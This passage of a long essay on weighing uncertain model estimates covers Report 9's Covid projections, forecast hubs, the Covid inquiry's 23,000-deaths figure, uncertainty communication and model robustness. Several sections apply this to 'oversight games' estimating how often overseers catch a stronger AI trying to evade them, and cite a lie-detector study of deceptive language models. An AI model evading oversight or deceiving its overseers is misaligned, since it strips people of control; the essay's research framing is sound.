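Estimating how many lives the measures saved requires much more accuracy. Wood and colleagues subtract recorded deaths from the half million projected and get an upper limit of around 300,000 lives. Assuming a cost of £1 trillion and ten years of life lost per death, they calculate that each year of life saved cost more than ten times what the health service normally pays per year of life gained from a new drug. But if accounting for differences between people halves the projection to 250,000, subtracting the 226,000 recorded deaths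 leaves only 24,000 lives saved, a reduction of more than 90%. All estimates of what another policy would have achieved, including the Covid inquiry's later estimate of deaths from delay, use the same kind of subtraction.

### Projections that change their own outcome

Report 9 could also change the epidemic it modelled. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* recounts that the next day's Daily Telegraph reported Ferguson's figures, and that a press briefing on them was called "jaw-dropping". Someone who reads that half a million people may die is more likely to stay at home, and a minister who reads it is more likely to close schools. At an *R*₀ of 2.4, the epidemic starts to shrink once people cut their infectious contacts by about 58%.

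A simple example with invented numbers shows why this makes prediction difficult. Suppose 500,000 people will die if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 deaths in a published forecast scare people into preventing 6. If the forecast is *p*, the number of deaths will be

500,000 − 0.6*p*.

A forecast of 500,000 deaths leads to 200,000 and so looks far too high, while a forecast of 200,000 leads to 380,000 and looks far too low. Only a forecast of 312,500 comes true. But publishing it would lead to 112,500 more deaths than publishing the forecast of 500,000, so a health adviser should not be judged only on whether the forecast comes true.

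Stating a condition avoids part of this problem. "If nobody changes their behaviour, 500,000 people will die" can be correct however people react to it. But the condition is unrealistic, because many people would have stayed at home once hospitals filled up, even without government measures. Report 9 left out such voluntary changes because, Ferguson explains, nobody had a tested model of them. The projection was a reasonable baseline for comparing policies, but it was not a prediction of what would have happened if the government had done nothing.

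The report's own effect is hard to judge because there is no comparable epidemic in which it never appeared. Ferguson thinks the British government had essentially made its decision the day before publication, and other European countries had acted earlier. People could also see what was happening in Italian hospitals.

The way officials describe a figure can also weaken its effect. The government's scientific advisers adopted a fatality rate of 1% for planning, but as part of a "reasonable worst case". Ferguson thought 1% was the most likely value, and he suspects that the label encouraged officials to expect a milder epidemic. On 10 March he asked officials from the prime minister's office whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like.

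### Forecasts that could be scored

Other epidemic models were tested against real outcomes within weeks. From April 2020, dozens of research groups submitted weekly forecasts of deaths to the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, mostly for the next four weeks. Policy and behaviour usually change less over a few weeks than over a year, and the forecasters had to include any changes they expected. The Hub could then compare the forecasts with the deaths that followed.

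The Hub scored ranges as well as single numbers. For a range meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, the penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Suppose one group forecasts 900 to 1,100 deaths and another forecasts 800 to 1,200. If 1,000 people die, the first group does better, with a penalty of 200 against 400. If 1,150 people die, the first group's penalty rises to 200 + 10 × 50, or 700, while the second group's stays at 400. The score therefore penalizes both vague and overconfident forecasts. The Hub combined these penalties across several ranges.

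The Hub's evaluation covered 27 models between April 2020 and October 2021. About two-thirds were more accurate than a simple baseline that assumed weekly deaths would stay at their latest level. Errors were three to five times larger for forecasts 20 weeks ahead than for those one week ahead.

The most consistently accurate forecast was a combination of the groups' forecasts. Individual models did well at some times and places and badly at others, and their errors partly cancelled out. British government advisers also combined models, typically 8 to 12 of them, for projections of less than four weeks. Combining models reduces only the errors that differ between them.

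The US Covid-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, tried to test projections covering several months. In a typical round, it chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the spread of a new variant, and gave each a high and a low value. Several teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each of the four resulting scenarios. By the time of its published evaluation, the Hub had collected nearly 1.8 million projections.

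A projection of this kind can fail because the scenario did not happen or because the model was wrong about what would follow. The Hub tried to separate these causes by checking how long each scenario's assumptions had stayed close to reality. They did so for an average of 22 weeks, usually until an unexpected variant made them obsolete. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained the outcome about as often as they were supposed to.

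This is good evidence that epidemic models can answer "what if" questions a few months ahead. But by 2021 the teams had a year of data on how the virus spread and how people responded, which Ferguson's team did not have in March 2020. The Hub also chose plausible scenarios, whereas Report 9's do-nothing scenario was already out of date on the day it was published, so there was no 22-week period in which to score it.

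### What a calculation by hand could show

The size of the danger did not depend on having a detailed simulation. Great Britain had about 65 million people. With an *R*₀ of 2.4, the century-old theory that treats everyone as identical implies that 88% of them would catch a new virus if nothing changed. Allowing for differences between age groups lowers this to about 80%. At a fatality rate of 0.9%, the number of deaths is

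65 million × 0.8 × 0.009,

or about 470,000. The same calculation for 330 million Americans gives about 2.4 million, slightly above Report 9's 2.2 million.

The fatality rate was the hardest part to estimate, because nobody knew how many mild infections the Chinese authorities had missed. An estimated 18% of confirmed cases in Wuhan died. Between 29 January and 8 February, 12 flights took foreigners home from Wuhan, and everyone on board had a test whether or not they felt ill. From these tests, Ferguson's team estimated that about 1% of people in the city were infected at the peak. They assumed that an infected person tests positive for 14 days, which meant the official count included only about one infection in 19. Dividing 18% by 19 gives a fatality rate of a little under 1%.

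The team published its first estimate of the fatality rate on 10 February, five weeks before Report 9. More data and an adjustment for Britain's older population later produced the 0.9% figure, with a range from 0.4% to 1.4%. With that range, the hand calculation gives about 210,000 to 730,000 deaths. Report 9's own range of 410,000 to 550,000 was much narrower because it varied *R*₀ but not the fatality rate. Report 9 included more detail about households and workplaces, but the hand calculation gave a more honest picture of the uncertainty.

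The range would widen further if the calculation allowed for the differences between people that Wood and colleagues describe. With 44% infected and a fatality rate of 0.4%, it gives about 110,000 deaths. Even that many deaths would have been enough to justify preparing hospitals and quickly finding out how far the virus had spread.

Ferguson's team needed a model to estimate when hospitals would fill up and whether quarantining households would work better than closing schools, because the calculation by hand does not show either. He thinks a simpler model would have shown the difference between mitigation and suppression. The model's answers also depended more on guesswork than the hand calculation did. For example, to estimate the effect of closing pubs, restaurants and other gathering places, he quickly searched for surveys of how people spend their time and judged that crowding tripled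 the risk of infection.

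## The Covid inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths

In November 2025, more than five years after Report 9, another figure from Imperial College's modellers made headlines. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, had examined how the country's governments handled the pandemic. In the executive summary of its *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (2025), the inquiry wrote that modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March 2020, a week before the real one, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

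The figure came from a peer-reviewed paper that gave a wide range around it. The inquiry's executive summary left out the range and described a different policy from the one modelled in the paper.

### From a paper to a headline

Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), including Ferguson, modelled England's epidemic from March to December 2020 in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They had far better data than the Report 9 team, and fitted their model separately for seven regions to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibodies in donated blood. They then reran the model with a different date for the first lockdown.

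| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | – |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The 23,000 figure is 48,600 minus 25,600. That is a 47% reduction, so the inquiry's 48% presumably reflects rounding or a slightly different count of deaths. Subtracting the ends of the range instead gives roughly 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths, or a cut of 21% to 67%. Even this range is approximate, because it treats the 48,600 as exact.

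Infections were multiplying, so small differences in timing had large effects. In the model, locking down a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths, and locking down a week later would have added 84,000. Knock and colleagues also warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn restrictions had come earlier too. The 23,000 figure is an estimate of deaths avoided by July 2020, and the number avoided over the whole pandemic may differ.

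The wording became firmer in the executive summary. It varied again in Hallett's statement on the *Module 2 Report*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, and news reports such as the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* and Hong Kong's RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025).

| Where the figure appeared | Wording |
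|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues' paper | An earlier lockdown "could have reduced" deaths |
| The inquiry's main text | "estimated"; "could have" |
| The executive summary | "modelling has established"; "would have been reduced" |
| Hallett's statement | "the evidence suggests"; "would have been reduced" |
| The "In Brief" summary | "Modelling shows"; "would have been" |
| BBC | The delay "led to 23,000 more deaths" |
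| RTHK's headline | The delay "cost 23,000 lives" |

Apart from "established", no change looks outrageous on its own. RTHK's article used "could have" below the headline. But someone who saw only the headline had no reason to suspect that the number came from a model.

### Which measures came a week earlier

In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, wrote to the inquiry about the sentence. In his letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026), he objected that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated confidence in the 48% and could mislead the public. He pointed out that an interval around an estimate covers only part of the uncertainty, because the model also rests on assumptions. He did not dispute the inquiry's conclusions.

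His other objection was about the counterfactual. On 16 March 2020 the government had asked people to isolate if they had symptoms, quarantine with their households and keep their distance from others. The mandatory lockdown followed on 23 March. The executive summary attributed the 23,000 deaths to moving the lockdown alone, but Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the researchers had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures a week earlier.

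To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose daily infections quadruple each week without any measures, grow by half each week under voluntary measures, and fall as soon as a lockdown begins. On 9 March there are 1,000 new infections a day.

| Voluntary measures | Lockdown | Peak daily infections | Cut in the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 23 March | 6,000 | – |
| None beforehand | 16 March | 4,000 | 33% |
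| 9 March | 16 March | 1,500 | 75% |

The executive summary described the policy in the middle row, but the researchers had modelled something like the policy in the last row. Moving only the lockdown earlier would probably have saved fewer than 23,000 lives, although the published results do not show how many fewer.

Knock and colleagues described their scenario only as locking down a week earlier, so the inquiry's staff could not have caught this mistake by careful reading. They would have had to ask one of the modellers what else had changed in the scenario.

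### The inquiry's reply

Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, and blamed the effort to condense an 800-page report. He promised stronger checks on statistics in the summaries of the eight reports still to come, and said the inquiry would publish his letter alongside the report. He did not offer to reword the executive summary.

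Connah explained that the inquiry kept its conclusion because Hallett had relied on all the evidence, not on one model. Hallett had accepted a consensus among witnesses that the lockdown should have come a week earlier and that this would have saved many thousands of lives.

That is a reasonable defence of the general conclusion. Infections were growing quickly in mid-March, so almost any effective measure would have prevented more infections if it had started sooner. But the consensus is not entirely independent of the modelling, because some of the witnesses were modellers, including Ferguson.

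Connah's answer about the counterfactual is less convincing. He wrote that Ferguson's clarification "does not change the position", partly because the main report already explained that modelling is uncertain. But the figure was for a different policy, and a caveat about uncertainty does not correct that error.

### Whether the estimate itself is sound

The regulator did not assess the quality of the model. Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt it to do so in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*. In the original model, the trend in how easily the virus spreads can change only on the dates of important policy changes. If people began staying at home a few days before a lockdown, the model's estimate of the lockdown's effect could include some of the effect of that earlier change.

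Wood and Wit let the trend change at any time, and altered two of the assumed delays between infection, symptoms and hospital treatment. In their version, infections were probably already falling before the lockdown on 23 March. They concluded that the original model was not a sound basis for estimating deaths under different lockdown dates. Wood added in The Spectator that a different method had given the same result for all three English lockdowns, and called the claim of about 20,000 avoidable deaths "rather questionable".

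This criticism counts more against the policy in the executive summary than against the one the researchers modelled. If the voluntary measures had already turned the epidemic around, bringing only the lockdown forward would have saved relatively few people, but starting the voluntary measures earlier could still have saved a great many.

The number of deaths an earlier announcement would have prevented depends on why people changed their behaviour. Steven Riley, Ferguson's colleague, told the inquiry that transmission falls when people act differently, whether or not a government has told them to (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023*, 2023). Making the announcement a week earlier, on 9 March, would not have brought forward any change in behaviour caused by the alarming news from Italian hospitals.

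Other reactions were less technical. Johnston (2026) reported in GB News's *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. That is a fair criticism of the executive summary, though "speculative" is too dismissive of a model fitted to so many kinds of data. The British Medical Association, a core participant in the inquiry, agreed that governments had done too little, too late. Its article, *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, repeated the number without a range.

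Acting a week earlier would probably have prevented thousands of deaths by July 2020. The evidence is too weak to put the number at 23,000, and weaker still for the claim that a mandatory lockdown alone would have prevented them.

### Likelihood and confidence

The range around Knock and colleagues' estimate shows how uncertain the result is if their model is right, but Wood and Wit question whether it is. A word such as "estimated" does not distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty, but the IPCC has a separate scale for each.

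Its likelihood scale gives words fixed meanings in terms of probability. These are the main ones:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Its confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and no percentages. Authors choose a level based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far it agrees. If they use a likelihood term without a confidence level, readers can assume confidence is high or very high.

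The IPCC's 2021 report used both scales for climate sensitivity. It gave a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end. Policymakers could not have learned from a single margin of error that the evidence against very high warming was weaker than the evidence against very low warming.

The inquiry could have used this approach and written that, according to one model, starting all the restrictions a week earlier would have prevented roughly 10,000 to 33,000 deaths by July, and that it had medium or low confidence in the model. To choose between "medium" and "low", the inquiry would have had to take a position on Wood and Wit's criticism.

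Few readers look up the scales' definitions, and people differ considerably in how they understand words such as "likely", so it is safer to print the percentage beside the word.

### Uncertainty and trust

Officials may leave out a range because they fear readers will stop trusting the number or the people who produced it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether readers do lose trust, in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a fifth on the BBC News website.

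In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the number and a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and it could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.5 when it appeared alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The difference between the first two could easily have been due to chance.

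Pooling the four online experiments gave more precise results. The table shows the effects compared with stating no uncertainty, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

| Effect on | Numerical range | Sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

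An effect of 0.15 is small. If we picked one reader who had seen the range and one who had not, the first would trust the number less about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the range made no difference. The same comparison for the sentence would give about 65%.

The BBC experiment involved 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Changing "3.9%" to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" made the number seem slightly more uncertain, but had no detectable effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians.

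Adding only the word "estimated" did not make the number seem noticeably more uncertain, either on the BBC website or in an online experiment. This weakens Connah's point that the inquiry's main text had used more appropriate language. "Estimated" would have been more accurate than "established" in the executive summary, but many readers might not have noticed the difference.

Readers also paid little attention to how wide a range was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, readers found the number about equally uncertain. A range of 10,000 to 33,000 might therefore need an explanation, for instance that the true effect could be less than half the headline figure.

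*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with Covid statistics. Early in the pandemic, the researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. A vague sentence about uncertainty could reduce trust in both. A further study of 2,309 people in the UK found that ranges also had little effect when the figures were projections of future deaths, which is closer to how governments use models.

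Kerr and colleagues, however, mention an earlier study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing projected Covid deaths as a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes surveys in which ranges made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of people but dishonest or incompetent to 8–20%. A range seems to reduce trust only slightly on average, though it will put some readers off.

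These experiments mostly concern what Kerr and colleagues call direct uncertainty, which is doubt about the number itself. The main problem with both the 23,000 figure and the oversight games is indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the evidence behind the number. The experiments do not show how people react to a warning that the model may have the wrong form. A specific warning might reduce trust less than a vague one, but that is a guess. Some loss of trust would be appropriate, since people ought to rely less on a number based on weak evidence.

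### Rewriting an oversight result

Suppose an official has one sentence in a policy summary for the oversight games, and the first draft reads:

> Modelling has established that oversight of advanced AI will fail 90% of the time.

"Established" is wrong for the same reason as in the inquiry's summary, but changing it to "estimated" would leave bigger problems. One is that the results came from simplified games between language models, and the draft presents them as a forecast about the world.

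The draft also omits that the estimates apply when the AI is 400 rating points more capable than its overseer and is trying to get past it. The official could explain in a note what a 400-point gap means.

The 90% hides the variation too. Estimated success ranged from 9% in Wargames to 52% in Debate. The sentence has to make clear that this is a range across games, because readers may otherwise take it for a margin of error, which the researchers did not calculate. Finally, no two models in the games were 400 points apart, and the researchers did not test the oversight that any real company uses. A better sentence would be:

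> Researchers extrapolated from simplified games between AI models to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an AI that was 400 rating points stronger and trying to evade it. Their estimates ranged from 9% to 52%, depending on the game. They did not test a gap that large or oversight in a real company.

The sentence does not use "likely" or "unlikely", because on the IPCC's scale those words would normally imply high confidence. An editor will want to shorten the sentence because it is long, and should cut the percentages before the setting. "In simplified games between AI models, oversight worked less well as the gap in ability grew" is still accurate. Cutting the setting first could leave "AI oversight works 9% to 52% of the time", which is inaccurate.

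## What the cases share, and how to weigh a figure whose model may be wrong

Reactor engineers, climate economists and epidemic modellers all gave governments numbers that nobody could check at the time. The table compares their figures with the estimates from the oversight games.

| Estimate | Basis in established science | Outcomes to test it against | Sensitivity to the model's form | Use of the figure | What survived criticism |
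|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety study | Strong for physics and parts, weak for shared failures | Two core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years | Moderate | Reassuring the public, later ranking weak points | Event trees, fault trees and much of the ranking |
| Cost of climate change | Strong for warming, weak for economic damage | None at several degrees of warming | High: one dispute moved a loss from 19% to 6% | Judging US rules, testing banks | The case for counting the harm at all |
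| Report 9 | Strong for how epidemics grow, weak for behaviour | None for the do-nothing case | Moderate for total deaths, high for suppression | Supporting the UK lockdown | The fatality rate, and the warning about hospitals |
| Covid inquiry's 23,000 deaths | As for Report 9, with far more data | None for the earlier lockdown | High | Judging past decisions | The claim that acting earlier would have saved many lives |
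| Oversight games | Little beyond a rating formula from chess | New games, but no record of real oversight | High: 9% to 52%, depending on the game | Public warnings about AI | The trend towards harder oversight as the gap in ability grows |

Critics did the most damage to the headline figures. What survived was usually a method, a ranking or a direction of change.

The errors went in both directions. The reactor study's meltdown rate was probably too low by a factor of a few, while Report 9's estimate of 510,000 deaths was probably too high, perhaps by a factor of two. A minister therefore cannot use these errors to decide whether to adjust an AI estimate up or down. Famous disputes are also a biased sample, because few people write about models that turned out to be right.

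### Where the oversight games are weaker and stronger

The oversight games have nothing like the failure records that engineers kept for reactor parts. Climate economists guess at the damage from severe warming, but physicists can tell them roughly how much warming to expect. No similar theory predicts how good a more capable AI will be at evading its overseers. Epidemic modellers have a century-old theory of how infections spread, and they can check short-term forecasts against what happened within weeks. Even the model behind the inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths, which simulated a scenario that never happened, was fitted to the real epidemic.

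Records of real oversight would help, but they barely exist. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Until companies use these protocols and publish how often they miss something, nobody can compare the games with the real oversight they are supposed to represent.

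Researchers can cheaply rerun the games on new models, which is a big advantage over the other cases. They cannot melt down reactors to check a predicted rate, and they cannot repeat the Earth's warming or the events of March 2020.

New models can remove some of the extrapolation. The weakest of the original 14 models had a general rating of 1103, so any model rated 1503 or higher on the same scale would be at least 400 points ahead of it. Researchers could observe games across that gap instead of calculating the result. This would test the fitted lines, but not whether results from the games apply to real companies.

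### Can a small error in a model ruin its predictions?

Every model in the table is wrong in some way, so it matters whether small errors in a model's form cause only small errors in its results. Philosophers of science have argued about this for more than a decade.

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use the example of fish in a pond. Let *r* be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and let *q* stand for *r*(1 − *r*). A modeller thinks that next week's share will be

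4*q*.

The true rule, after some algebra, is

3.92*q* + 0.32*q*².

Over one week, the two rules never differ by more than 0.005, which is half a percent of the pond's capacity. The table compares the rules when both start with the pond 30% full.

| Week | Modeller's prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 45% | 35% |
| 10 | 4% | 35% |

This happens because the system is chaotic. Small differences roughly double each week on average, and 0.005 doubled eight times is 1.28, which is more than the whole range from an empty pond to a full one.

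Forecasters usually deal with chaos by running a model from many slightly different starting points and reporting probabilities. That works if only the starting point is uncertain. Frigg and colleagues tried it with 1,024 starting points, using the same wrong rule in every run. The modeller's probabilities matched the true ones fairly well after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks they hardly overlapped, and the modeller considered the events that happened very unlikely.

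Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect, in which a tiny change in the starting point leads to a very different outcome. They conclude that even the slightest error in the form of a nonlinear model (one whose outputs are not proportional to its inputs) compromises its probabilities as a guide to decisions. They also think that anyone who predicts with such a model should have to show that it is stable.

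Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that this does not follow. The general argument relies on structural stability. A model is structurally stable if every sufficiently similar model behaves in the same general way. It lacks this property if, however narrowly "similar" is defined, at least one similar model behaves differently. That doesn't mean that most similar models behave differently, or that the differences are large or appear quickly. The solar system lacks structural stability, yet astronomers predict the positions of the planets very well.

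Nabergall and colleagues accept that small errors in a model's form sometimes matter a lot. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, a European weather model correctly predicted that it would hit New York, while an American model predicted that it would head out to sea. But they report that most small changes to climate and weather models do not have such large effects, and they think people have to judge each model on evidence about that model.

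Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that these criticisms fail. But their summary of the claim is narrower than the 2014 version, because it applies only *if* a model is structurally unstable. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, points out that both sides agree that errors in a model's form can be a problem in some cases, and disagree mainly about how many. Lam wants modellers to check that their particular predictions are stable enough for the purpose, but does not want to require structural stability, since that might disqualify most climate models.

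The reply seems right about models in general. The fish pond proves that a tiny error *can* be disastrous, but it is unusually chaotic. In a reactor fault tree, if one probability along a path is 10% too high, the result for that path is also 10% too high. While infections are growing, an epidemic model is more like the pond.

Small errors also stay small in a single oversight game, where an error of 10 rating points changes the overseer's estimated chance of winning by at most 1.4 percentage points. The main concern is that extending the lines beyond the data could make the ratings wrong by hundreds of points. A chain of overseers might be more like the pond if each one passed its faults on to the next, but the published calculation doesn't include this.

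### When different models agree

If nobody can show that a model has the right form, one option is to build several with different forms and see which results they share. The biologist Richard Levins defended this approach in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), which argues that no manageable model can be as general, realistic and precise as possible at once. He preferred to give up precision and predict only whether a quantity would rise or fall.

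Even a rough model contains artificial assumptions, so Levins compared models with different, independent assumptions. If the models still gave similar results, he called the shared result robust.

One result that failed this test was that a fast-breeding species has a smaller average population. It follows from a standard equation in which a population grows towards the limit its environment can support. When that limit drops, fast breeders also decline faster. Adding one term to the equation, for outside predators, can reverse the result. If predators take 10% of the animals each year and the limit is 1,000, a species with a growth rate of 20% a year settles at a population of 500, while one with a growth rate of 50% settles at 800.

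Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, gives an example of a result that passed. Suppose a pesticide kills both an insect and the predator that eats it. In the simplest model, the average number of predators per insect is

*rb* / *m*,

where *r* is the insects' growth rate, *m* is the predators' death rate and *b* is how efficiently predators turn food into offspring. The pesticide lowers *r* and raises *m*, so there are fewer predators per insect. If *b* is 0.1, *r* falls from 1 to 0.8 and *m* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the ratio goes from one predator for every five insects to about one for every nine. The same thing happens in models that limit the number of insects or how much a predator can eat. The simplest model also predicts that the two populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever, but this prediction disappears once the number of insects has a limit.

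Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement between models guarantees that a shared result is true only if at least one of the models is true. Modellers usually know that all their models are false. Levins replied that modellers still use observations to choose what the models have in common and to test what they predict.

Weisberg answers with a conditional claim that if a certain mechanism is present and nothing else interferes, a certain effect will follow. Comparing models can support that claim, but somebody still has to check that the mechanism exists in the case at hand. This seems the right way to read agreement between models. Agreement shows which simplifications don't matter, provided the models differ in the ones we are worried about.

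Studies of AI oversight only partly agree. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* lists several with quite different designs. In one, weak supervisors drew out only part of a strong model's ability. In another, stronger debaters made AI judges only modestly more accurate. These results fit the trend in the oversight games. But in a study that used a lie detector to oversee models from Meta's Llama 3 family, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The detector caught 99% of lies in that test, and that decline held only if it caught at least 80%.

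A robust result about oversight would therefore probably be conditional. Stronger systems may be harder to oversee if the overseer has to rely on its own judgement, but not necessarily if it has a very good tool.

### When models share a mistake

Models built by people with the same training, using the same data, can all be wrong in the same way. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Parker looked for conditions under which agreement between climate models would make a prediction likely to be true, and concluded that the models of the time did not meet them. According to the philosopher Corey Dethier, the apparent consensus is that agreement between climate models adds little support to claims about the future.

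Shared mistakes are a particular problem for the oversight games, because language models play every role. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance, but they did so 60% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

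When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it inflated the scores of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Replacing the Narrator in Wargames with another language model would therefore be a weaker check than it seems.

Asking several language models to estimate the risk has the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models' errors are about the same size, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8%. Averaging forecasts from three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by 32%.

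### Putting doubt about the model into the estimate

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a way to include doubt about a whole argument. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A model supplies only P(*X* given *A*), the risk if its assumptions are good enough, so the other numbers have to come from other sources.

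Suppose a minister thinks there is a 5% chance that a model of AI oversight is sound, and that the risk of losing control is 10% if it isn't. If the model says 90%, the minister's estimate should be

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14,

or 14%. If the model says 0.1%, the estimate should be

0.001 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095,

or about 9.5%. The two models disagree by a factor of 900, but the minister's estimates differ by less than five percentage points. They would move further apart if the minister had more confidence in the model.

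| Chance that the model is sound | Estimate if the model says 90% | Estimate if the model says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 95% | 86% | 0.6% |

Doubt about a model limits how reassuring its figure can be. In the first row, the estimate would be 9.5% even if the model's figure were zero, because that much comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the risk would be 10% when a company's model is wrong, the company cannot show that the risk is below 1% unless the regulator is at least 90% confident in the model.

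Doubt also lowers alarming figures, for the same reason, as the 90% shows. Ord and colleagues focus on very low estimates because even a slight doubt can be many times larger than the estimate itself. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the true risk would be one in 1,000 if it were, the total risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

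*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be nearly that sure that an argument contains no mistake.

The astronomical argument for the safety of the Brookhaven collider did turn out to have a gap. If such collisions destroyed planets, only people on planets that had been lucky would be alive to ask whether the collisions were safe. Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still less than one in a trillion a year.

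### How to judge whether a model is sound

Ord and colleagues split *A* into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954, shows how the second part can fail. The designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

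For the oversight games, the theory is roughly that general ability determines skill at oversight. The model adds the assumptions that the lines are straight and the steps are independent. If the theory has a 25% chance of being adequate, the model has a 20% chance of being adequate given that the theory is, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being correct, then the whole argument has about a 5% chance of being sound. These numbers are guesses, but if they are close, checking the code again could hardly change the result, while testing the lines on new models could change it a lot.

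A second argument can reduce the doubt if it does not depend on the first. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider, arguing first that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, a black hole would still have to lose its electric charge to be dangerous, which it should not be able to do. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars limited how quickly a black hole could grow. Three oversight games with the same rating formula would not give this protection, because a flaw in the formula would affect all three.

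The formula has two weaknesses. It treats a model as either sound or not, though many models are roughly right. It also depends on the risk if the model is wrong, which is often the hardest number to estimate. In the minister's calculation, raising that number from 10% to 50% would raise the result from 14% to 52%, so it matters more than the results of the games.

Still, the formula produces an estimate about the world that includes the doubts. Thompson and Smith argue in *Escape from model land* that decisions based on such estimates are more robust than decisions that are optimal only inside an imperfect model.

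### Treating the result as evidence

The minister could instead start with a probability that real oversight will fail, then adjust it according to how much more likely the games' result would be if oversight fails than if it works. This avoids having to decide whether the model is sound.

Suppose the minister thinks there is a 20% chance that real oversight will fail, and overseers then usually lose in the games. If real oversight will fail, the chance of this result might be 80%. But the chance might be 60% even if real oversight will work, because overseers in the games have few of the tools a company would have.

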